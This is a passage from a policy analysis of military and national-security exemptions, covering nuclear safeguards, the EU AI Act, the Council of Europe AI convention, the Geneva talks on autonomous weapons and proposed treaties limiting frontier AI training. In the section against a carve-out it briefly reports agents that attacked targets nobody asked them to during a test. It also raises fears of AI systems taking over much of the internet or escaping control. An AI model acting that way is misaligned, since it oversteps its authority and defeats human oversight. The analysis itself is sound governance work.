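Brazil's fuel is less dangerous in itself, but Brazil makes it at home and can enrich uranium. If the special procedures covered its fuel plants as well as the submarine, they could keep inspectors from seeing the steps that matter most. A sealed core of weapons-grade uranium from abroad may therefore be easier to verify than low-enriched fuel that a state makes itself.

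The larger worry is that other states will seek the same exemption. Rauf argues that all three programmes will exploit serious weaknesses in the safeguards system, and InDepthNews expects the first two arrangements to set precedents for every later one. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. If the agency lets Australia withhold fuel from inspection because other governments trust Australia, it will need a reason other than trust to refuse the same terms to a government like Iran's.

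### Managed access

"Managed access" lets inspectors see enough to settle a specific question while the host conceals everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to do this in a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of searching them all.

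The model Additional Protocol has a similar provision, but managed access under it must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A host that keeps something covered must help answer the inspectors' question another way. A right of refusal like the one in section 307 imposes no such duty.

Managed access has a good record when inspectors have a narrow question to answer. Since the 1980s, IAEA inspectors have made short-notice visits to the halls where countries enrich uranium in centrifuges. The design of these machines is a commercial secret and would be useful to anyone who wants a bomb, but inspectors do not need to study it. They look for changes to the pipework that would allow higher enrichment. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant. Brazil and the IAEA settled the dispute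 by leaving the centrifuges behind panels and giving inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves around them.

New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, used managed access at working missile bases. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host showed them its front section with covers over the warheads. They could count the warheads but not study their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020, and inspections never resumed. Each country was both host and inspector, so each had a reason to give the access it wanted in return.

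Chemical plants have been harder to verify because inspectors may need to look almost anywhere on a site to confirm that it makes no banned chemicals. Tucker found that American officials drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly, and restricted movement inside them so much, that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. Other hosts limited access to plant records, and the rules let them copy everything in an inspector's notebook and laptop. These measures protected secrets, but they could leave inspectors unable to tell whether a plant was making banned chemicals.

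For submarines, managed access would probably mean checking the fuel before and after the exempt period. Inspectors could confirm how much uranium goes into a reactor and put tamper-evident seals on the reactor once it is closed. They could then check the seals when the submarine is in port and measure the fuel again when it is removed decades later. They would not need to see how the reactor works. The supplier might still object that the amount of uranium is secret, although paragraph 14 requires Australia to report the total.

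## What do existing AI rules leave out for military and national security use?

The first general rules on artificial intelligence, mainly the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention, exclude most military and national security uses. This goes further than keeping inspectors out of military sites. European governments defend the Act's exclusion partly by arguing that international law is the better place for military rules. But governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on anything binding.

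### The EU AI Act

The AI Act took effect in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or helps police assess evidence. Article 2(3) excludes:

- member states' powers over national security, whoever does the work for them
- AI systems that anyone sells, deploys or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes
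- systems kept outside the EU, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes

The AI Act's coverage depends on purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's does, but the Act has no equivalent of the convention's check on types and quantities. Such a check would be hard to design because the same facial recognition program can serve an airport, a police force or an army.

Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, explains how the exemption works when a system moves between military and civilian use.

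| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army orders a surveillance system that only it uses | No |
| A company sells one system to both the army and the police | Yes, to the company and the police, but not to the army's use |
| Police borrow the army's system for a week | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
| An intelligence agency buys a civilian system | Not to the agency's use, but the company keeps its duties for the civilian product |

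Recitals are not binding, but these results mostly follow from the word "exclusively" in the article itself. The third case would be difficult in practice because the developer of a military system never had to test or document it as the Act requires, and the army may have classified whatever records exist. A police force might therefore be unable to use the system lawfully.

The line between policing and national security matters more from day to day. Under the EU AI Act, police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. A security service scanning the same crowd for the same attacker needs no approval under the Act, though national law may require it. Police must also register many of their high-risk systems in a non-public part of an EU database,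 where regulators can see them. Nobody has to register a system that falls under the national security exemption or tell a regulator that the exemption applies, so in practice the agencies using it largely decide for themselves whether a system qualifies.

The EU AI Act's exemption grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states added defence and national security in December 2022, and their version prevailed over the European Parliament's narrower one. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, reported in 2025 that France had led the push. The wider exemption may have secured enough votes to pass the law, but it did not bring more states under it, since an EU regulation binds all 27 member states whether or not they voted for it.

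Governments argue that the EU had little choice but to exclude national security, because its founding treaty makes it the "sole responsibility" of each member state. They add that intelligence work depends on secrecy. Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights reply that the treaty does not require a blanket exclusion. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security.

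That ruling concerned duties that governments imposed on private telecoms companies. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in Article 2(3) looks designed to prevent a similar result for AI companies. The critics therefore have a good case that the EU could have regulated firms that sell to security services, although the governments' legal argument is much stronger for armies.

The exemption refers to AI *systems*, but the Act has separate duties for general-purpose *models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A company that sells such a model in the EU must document it and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its serious risks. Those duties still apply when an army is one of its customers. It is less clear what applies to a model that a company supplies only to armed forces.

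The EU AI Act has hardly any compliance record yet. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Its high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them to December 2027. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months by now. A longer record would still not show how much activity continues under the exemption, because nobody has to report it.

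Other legislatures have made the same choice. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or security, but leaves the definition of what qualifies to a presidential decree, which at least gives outsiders a text to examine. In September 2026 campaigners compared the Korean and European exemptions at a side event to the Geneva talks. The event is listed in the programme of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

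### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It allows only one reservation, for federal states, so parties get most of their flexibility from Article 3, which sets out the convention's scope.

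Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. No government had to ask for this, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute keeps national defence outside its work.

Article 3(2) is looser. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The clause adds an "understanding" that such activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. According to the official commentary, the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, which again largely leaves the boundary to each government.

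This understanding creates no new duty, since states must obey international law anyway. How much protection it gives depends on which courts can enforce that law. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, even though Britain was acting for national security. Someone under surveillance by the United States, Canada or Japan cannot sue those countries in that court.

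Article 3 applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government must declare whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. Two parties can therefore accept the same treaty and regulate their AI industries very differently.

The negotiating record shows what was disputed but rarely who took each side. A draft published in December 2023 set out alternative versions of the article on scope. According to press reports from the talks, the United States, supported by Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, wanted to cover only public bodies by default, while the European Commission wanted to include companies. The choice in the final text is a compromise between the two. The national security clause is harder to attribute to the United States alone,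 because EU governments had already agreed on a similar exemption for the AI Act.

Dozens of civil society groups had urged the negotiators to treat public and private bodies alike and to drop any blanket exemption for national security. They argued that security services are among the bodies most likely to use AI in ways that threaten rights. Supporters of the compromise wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join, particularly the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

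By that measure the concession worked, but only in getting countries to sign. The United States, Israel, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. A year after the convention opened for signature, none of the signatories had ratified it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Biden administration signed it four months before leaving office, and the Trump administration took no step towards ratification in 2025. Neither Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, nor China took part in the talks.

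European states might well have joined a stricter text, because most were about to be bound by the AI Act anyway. If the United States never ratifies, they will have accepted weaker terms in return for only its signature. Nobody can judge compliance for some time, because a state has two years after becoming a party to send its first report. Even a government that joined during 2026 has until 2028. The report must cover public authorities and private companies, but not what the state does under the national security clause.

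### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess research on AI, and a regular "global dialogue" in which governments discuss how to regulate AI. The Assembly limited both to the non-military domain.

Neither body makes rules, so this exclusion does not permit any conduct that was previously banned. It will, however, leave governments without a shared assessment of what AI can do in targeting or military planning, though they will get one for areas such as medicine and the job market. The panel can still study abilities that have both civilian and military uses, such as finding flaws in software, as long as it does not examine the military uses.

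The United States opposed the panel even though its scope excluded military matters. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials objected to the UN having such a role in AI at all, so narrowing the scope could not resolve their objection.

The General Assembly deals with military AI separately. A resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution.

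### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also issued declarations about military AI itself. None of them is binding.

| Declaration | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

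The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to The Hague because of its invasion of Ukraine, and it has endorsed none of the four.

The American declaration contains the most practical detail. It calls for legal reviews of weapons, training for their users, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed that November left this out.

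Support for these declarations from the major powers fell between 2023 and 2026, even though none of the texts was binding. This does not fit well with the usual reason for accepting a non-binding text, which is that more states will join it. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals do not.

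We cannot tell how well the signatories have complied, because the declarations do not provide for inspections or require reporting, and most of the measures in them are carried out inside defence ministries. Some governments, including that of the United States, already had policies that included many of the same measures.

### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework that produced the looser mines protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". This mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), left open whether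 the result would be a treaty.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from that December, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still meets this definition if the parameters of its target are set in advance.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selecting the target is the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition leaves out software that only informs a human decision and weapons that deliver force against a target a person has already picked.

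| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area and dives on enemy radars | Yes | It finds the particular radar itself |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically | Probably | It detects, tracks and fires without an operator |
| A missile fired at a tank that a soldier has chosen | No | A person selected the target |
| A weapon sent against a particular formation that staff have identified | No | A person selected the group |
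| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No | It applies no force |

Advisory software is probably the largest exclusion. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that decision-support systems account for much of the automation now under way in military targeting. An officer who approves a long list of suggested targets at a few seconds each may exercise little real judgement, but the convention would still not cover the software that drew up the list. Governments can reasonably answer that the convention covers only weapons and that such software is not one, but no other international rules deal with it specifically.

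Delegates argued more about weapons sent against a group that a person has selected. Ireland's delegate called the exclusion a loophole, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The longer and farther such a weapon flies, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. For example, a column of military trucks may have mixed with civilian traffic an hour later. Brazil proposed wording that would account for time and circumstances, and several delegations supported it.

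Bangladesh's delegate tried to narrow the exclusion by proposing "a group of specific targets" instead of "a specific group of targets", because the latter wording might let a machine choose individual targets within a broad category. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, responded by stating for the record that the phrase means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks from it, the exclusion does not apply.

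The excluded weapons closely resemble what the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. But the American definition depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do. In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or main function and had not adopted them. The test is instead what the weapon can do, so a state can't avoid it by describing a fully autonomous drone as a semi-autonomous one with an extra mode.

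Sari sees another possible loophole in rules that cover only weapons that identify, select *and* engage targets. A state could give a person a token part in one of these steps and claim that the rules no longer apply. He would drop "identify" and define selection broadly enough to include identification.

### What the group removed

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing. The corresponding paragraph in the December draft told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It made an exception for training and developing countermeasures, "only in the minimum quantity necessary". This exception is very close to the landmine convention's exception for training.

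He explained the removal in a later session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text. Switzerland's delegate called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further cuts.

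More cuts followed within two days. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final report no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), while the earlier text covered all international law.

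Sari had argued that the requirements for predictability and the related qualities set the threshold for what a state may hand over to a machine, because an operator must be able to anticipate how a weapon will perform a task and account for its performance afterwards. Without the reference to these qualities, the text still requires human judgement and control but gives less guidance on whether a given weapon allows them.

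The narrower reference to law matters most away from the battlefield. Humanitarian law does not include human rights law, which allows the police to use lethal force only as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that police and other security forces could end up with autonomous weapons built to attack people.

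The Red Cross wanted two additions that the July draft lacked. One was a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the phrase that defines an anti-personnel mine in the landmine convention. The other would have restricted autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a machine that recognises the bus an hour later could kill civilians. The Red Cross also argues that people must make every legal judgement before they activate a weapon. Sari thinks this goes too far, because nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found.

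The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. A week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought some fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no case for new restrictions and said that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control, which would leave each state to judge its own compliance with the central requirement.

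Türkiye put its reading of the text on the record before the report was adopted. Its delegate said that every "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the detailed rules on choosing targets, so on this reading it accepts fewer duties than most other governments do. Türkiye also said that human control does not mean constant, direct control. The statement works like an interpretive declaration, although no treaty exists yet.

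### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

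On 21 November, the UN arms conference gave its experts on autonomous weapons two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. It did not adopt the treaty mandate that some had sought, and it put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is finished. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted it and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

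The new mandate is somewhat stronger than the old one because the experts will now draft an instrument, not just elements of one. But the governments that cut the text in September can cut it again and still refuse to make it binding. Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum, as Canada and Norway did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They would probably get stricter rules, perhaps including the ban on targeting people, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join. Russia has already called work in other forums counterproductive.

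The instrument is unfinished, so there is no record of compliance with it. The existing law of war applies to these weapons, and Human Rights Watch notes growing reports that armies are already using them. Checking whether armies use them lawfully is difficult, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a human choosing the target, and the wreckage seldom shows which happened. In September, the delegates removed a traceability requirement that was meant to help with this.

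## What would a military carve-out do to an international agreement on advanced AI?

In 2026 governments and AI companies began to propose limits on how developers build the most capable AI systems, regardless of how people use those systems. No international agreement on such limits exists yet, and most of the proposals leave open whether the limits would apply to armed forces.

### What the proposals cover

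On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The announcement does not mention military use. A military exemption would weaken the guardrail on independent checks most, because defence ministries seldom let outsiders examine their systems.

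The United States and China have addressed military use of AI only briefly. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Even if both governments honour it, it limits only how armies use AI, not which systems they build. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries go further and use their AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them.

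In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most capable models in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments if compliance can be verified. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. None of the three steps or five principles, as he lists them, mentions armed forces. Most of the duties would fall on companies, so a government that trained a model in its own laboratory might escape them. The same is true of a voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed in September. It deals with their internal controls, audits and boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super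 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Published draft treaties are more specific. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The draft measures a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

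The draft has no military exemption. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so their actual intentions would not matter, whereas intentions do matter under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Three provisions would nevertheless give the strongest states some room:

- The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto this, but nothing stops them from approving a military project.
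- Facilities that are sensitive for national security could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope this would win over armies and intelligence agencies, though they concede that other states might find it unfair.
- A challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a veto that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give its members.

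The third provision is close to a national security exemption for two countries, although their intelligence agencies would still monitor each other. The draft has no article on reservations, but the Vienna Convention bars reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and one that let a state's military train superintelligence would clearly be incompatible.

An older, simpler draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI helped to write it. A related policy paper had suggested exempting one international laboratory, a "Multinational AGI Consortium", but a reader pointed out in a discussion of the *international treaty for global compute caps* that the treaty text does not mention it.

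### Why AI is harder to divide than landmines

A landmine has one purpose. If a treaty lets an army keep some mines, other governments can count them, they stay where the army stores them, and the army can destroy them when the exception ends.

Military and civilian AI often come from the same model. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) described foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, as the basis for scientific discovery, military cyber operations and advanced manufacturing. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's Claude became the first leading model cleared for classified American government networks in 2025. Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It could limit how Claude was used, but no one could have divided Claude's training into civilian and military parts.

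The chips are just as hard to divide between military and civilian uses. A data centre can run a chatbot in the morning and train a model for planning cyberattacks in the afternoon, with no visible change to the building. Labelling some of its chips "military" identifies who controls them but reveals little about how they are used.

A trained model is a file that may cost billions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to copy. A defence ministry that trained a model under an exemption could pass it to a contractor with civilian customers, or a spy could steal it. Engineers could take the training methods to their next jobs. A company with access to the model could use its answers to train another one. Scher and colleagues accept that models already published cannot be recalled. Their draft does not try to stop people from using those models and limits only further training.

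An exception that let armies keep a fifth of their landmines would leave about a fifth of the stock able to do harm, but a single AI model that leaked from an exempt military programme could serve any number of users.

### The case for a carve-out

The strongest military powers may refuse to sign an agreement without a military carve-out. In June 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Defence ministries are unlikely to worry less about that than the head of a company that wants to slow AI development. Governments have already excluded national security from the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which ask much less of them than an agreement on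 advanced AI would.

Secrecy is a more specific obstacle. An army may want to adapt a model to its own intelligence reports. Under MIRI's draft, if that training exceeded 10^22 operations, the American army would need a Chinese inspector's signature and would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. A thousand H100s could reach that threshold in about seven hours. The draft includes protections for classified data, but it seems very unlikely that either government would accept the arrangement.

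Refusing all exceptions could also lead members to withdraw later, as the landmine convention's absolute ban may have done. To prevent this, MIRI's draft requires a state that withdraws to surrender or disable its large chip clusters within 12 months. A small country might comply under pressure, but a nuclear power that had decided it needed AI for its defence probably would not.

A treaty with a military carve-out could still cover a great deal, because companies build most of the leading models and own most of the chips. Binding those companies would slow commercial competition, give inspectors experience and reduce the number of organisations able to build a dangerous system.

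### The case against it

If the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, the risk is the same whether the builder is OpenAI, the American military or an international body. The reader of the compute cap treaty made this point about the proposed consortium.

Military projects may be more dangerous than civilian ones. Armed forces want models that can break into computers, deceive opponents and keep working without instructions. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack during a test. He fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A military programme would train some of the same skills on purpose, and secrecy would probably keep out the independent evaluators who might notice a problem.

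An exemption could also make war more likely. MIRI's draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one aim of the agreement is to prevent such conflict by removing the reason for pre-emptive attacks. From outside, a lawful military data centre would look much like an unlawful one, so an exemption would bring back the suspicion that leads to these attacks.

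Which side is right depends on what the treaty is for. Covering only the civilian sector would do much to slow a commercial race or keep dangerous tools from criminals. But if the aim is to prevent a system that nobody can control, one exempt builder is enough to defeat it.

### How large an exemption would be too large?

An invented example shows how quickly an exemption could undo a limit on training. A treaty bans runs of 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. One member has 10 million chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and exempts 15 per cent of them as military. The time for a run is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed:

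10^27 ÷ (1,500,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.67 million seconds, or about 19 days

The state would have finished the banned run in about three days using all 10 million of its chips. The treaty covers 85 per cent of those chips but delays the run by only 16 days. Even if the army kept nine-tenths of the exempt chips busy with other work, the remaining 150,000 would finish the run in a little over six months.

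To make the run take a year, the exemption would have to shrink to about 79,000 chips, or 0.8 per cent of the total.

These assumptions are reasonable, though the speed is probably too low. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, so the example assumes the state uses about 40 per cent of each chip's capacity. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent use, which gives about 10^15 operations a second per chip. At that speed, the limit for a one-year run falls to about 32,000 chips.

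| Exempt chips | Share of 10 million | Time at 4 × 10^14 operations a second | Time at about 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,500,000 | 15% | 19 days | 8 days |
| 500,000 | 5% | 58 days | 23 days |
| 79,000 | 0.8% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 32,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 years | 1 year |

Only one or two countries could realistically have ten million chips. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a measure that counts a faster chip as several H100s, and the total has grown quickly since. The United States probably has more than 10 million by now, and most other countries have far fewer.

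The example leaves out the need for chips to exchange data quickly when training a single model. Chhabra said in December 2025 that developers were gathering hundreds of thousands of chips together and would soon gather millions. While an army with 79,000 chips could put them all in one building, an army with 1.5 million spread over a dozen bases would take longer than 19 days because data would move more slowly between bases.

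Under MIRI's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, almost any exemption would leave enough chips for a banned training run. The 1.5 million chips would reach the limit in 28 minutes, and 79 chips could reach it in a year.

The number of chips that could safely be exempted would also fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a cap of 79,000 chips would have to drop to about 26,000 after one year and 9,000 after two to give the same protection. Their draft restricts research on such methods for this reason. A military exemption that covered research as well as chips would let the methods keep improving, and other countries might learn them.

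### Exempting uses but not training

The narrowest carve-out would let militaries use AI as they wished but keep all large training runs under the common rules. Militaries could run approved models on classified networks, for instance to translate intercepted messages or plan supply routes, without telling inspectors how they were using them.

For this to work, inspectors must be able to tell running a model from training one without reading the data. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs far more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does, so slow connections would prevent training but still let finished models run. The design could fail if researchers found good ways to train over slow connections, though the draft bans research on this. Some newer training methods also have a model produce and grade huge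 numbers of its own answers, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

A second weakness has become more serious since Scher and colleagues wrote. They thought the models of August 2025 probably couldn't advance AI research much by themselves. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing much of the recent acceleration in AI to models that help build their successors. An exemption for military use would therefore have to exclude AI research, and inspectors would need a way to check that no such research was being done under it.

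*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a possible safeguard. Developers would build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. An army's model could then refuse to help design a banned successor. But the army would have the model on its own computers and could retrain it to help, perhaps with a training run too small to need approval.

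### Capping and declaring exempt computing

If armies insist on training their own models, a treaty could exempt a fixed amount of computing for each state and require it to declare where the chips are. The limit should not be a percentage, because the exemption would then grow with the state's stock of chips. If the state in the example doubled its stock to 20 million chips, 0.8 per cent of them would be enough to finish the banned training run in six months.

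Other countries could check such a cap partly from outside the site. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 79,000 of them need about 55 megawatts before cooling, while 1.5 million need more than 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the power lines, and inspectors could meter the power at the fence without entering. But newer chips do more work per watt, so the permitted power would have to fall as the army replaced its equipment.

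Hidden chips are the greater problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure exceeds the cap of 79,000 exempt chips, so the cap's effectiveness depends on an accurate count of all other chips. Without one, a state could obey the cap at its declared base and train the banned model elsewhere.

A cap would also slow a banned training run without preventing it. The state could start training and wait a year for it to finish. The delay helps only if other governments find out about the run and are willing to act.

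### Confidential inspection

Managed access, already used at nuclear and chemical plants, could also work at military data centres, because inspectors need to know only whether the chips are training a large model. They might use sealed cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether it matches what the chips did.

The host and the inspectors would both have to trust the monitoring equipment. The host will fear that it sends secrets abroad, and the inspectors will fear that the host has altered it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls built into chips would need two to five years of development to withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Until then, the agreement would rely on inspectors at the site, or on switching the chips off where inspectors cannot get enough assurance, and armies would resist both measures.

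Published research on verification methods could also help anyone trying to evade the restrictions, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. But states cannot easily agree to install equipment they do not understand, so a treaty could not keep all the methods secret.

A government's right to refuse inspections would undo this design. If the United States and China could block challenge inspections of their own sites, as MIRI's draft allows, confidential inspection would work only while each was willing to let the other in. New START's inspections worked on that basis for years before they stopped.

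### Expiry dates

An exemption that ends on a fixed date might persuade a hesitant army to join while it prepares to comply. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change certain limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A military exemption could work the same way, so that any council member could end it by refusing to renew it.

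Expiry dates have often failed when the state was not ready in time, as when the Pentagon broke its promises on landmines and cluster munitions. An AI exemption would also leave models behind after it ended. Inspectors can watch a state destroy its landmines, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model. The state in the example could finish its run in the first three weeks of a five-year exemption.

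An expiry date is much safer for an exemption that covers use than for one that covers training. When a use exemption expires, the military loses its permission to keep using the system, but a training exemption may expire after the military has already trained the model.

### Reciprocal exemptions

Rival powers could also agree that each may exempt only what the other does, but they would have to decide what counts as equal. If the state with 10 million chips faced a rival with two million and both exempted 15 per cent, the larger state would have 1.5 million exempt chips and the rival 300,000. A run that took the larger state 19 days would take the rival 96. The rival would want equal numbers of chips, and the larger state would probably answer that it has more forces to support.

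Reciprocity would not deter a government that expects to win an AI race from seeking a military carve-out, because it may prefer neither side to be restricted. The United States leads in chips, so it has some reason to think this way.

Equal exemptions also don't protect the countries that lack them. If two countries reserve the right to use gas against each other, their own armies face most of the danger, but if they reserve the right to train an AI system that might escape control, every other country shares the risk and has no exemption of its own to offer in exchange for theirs.

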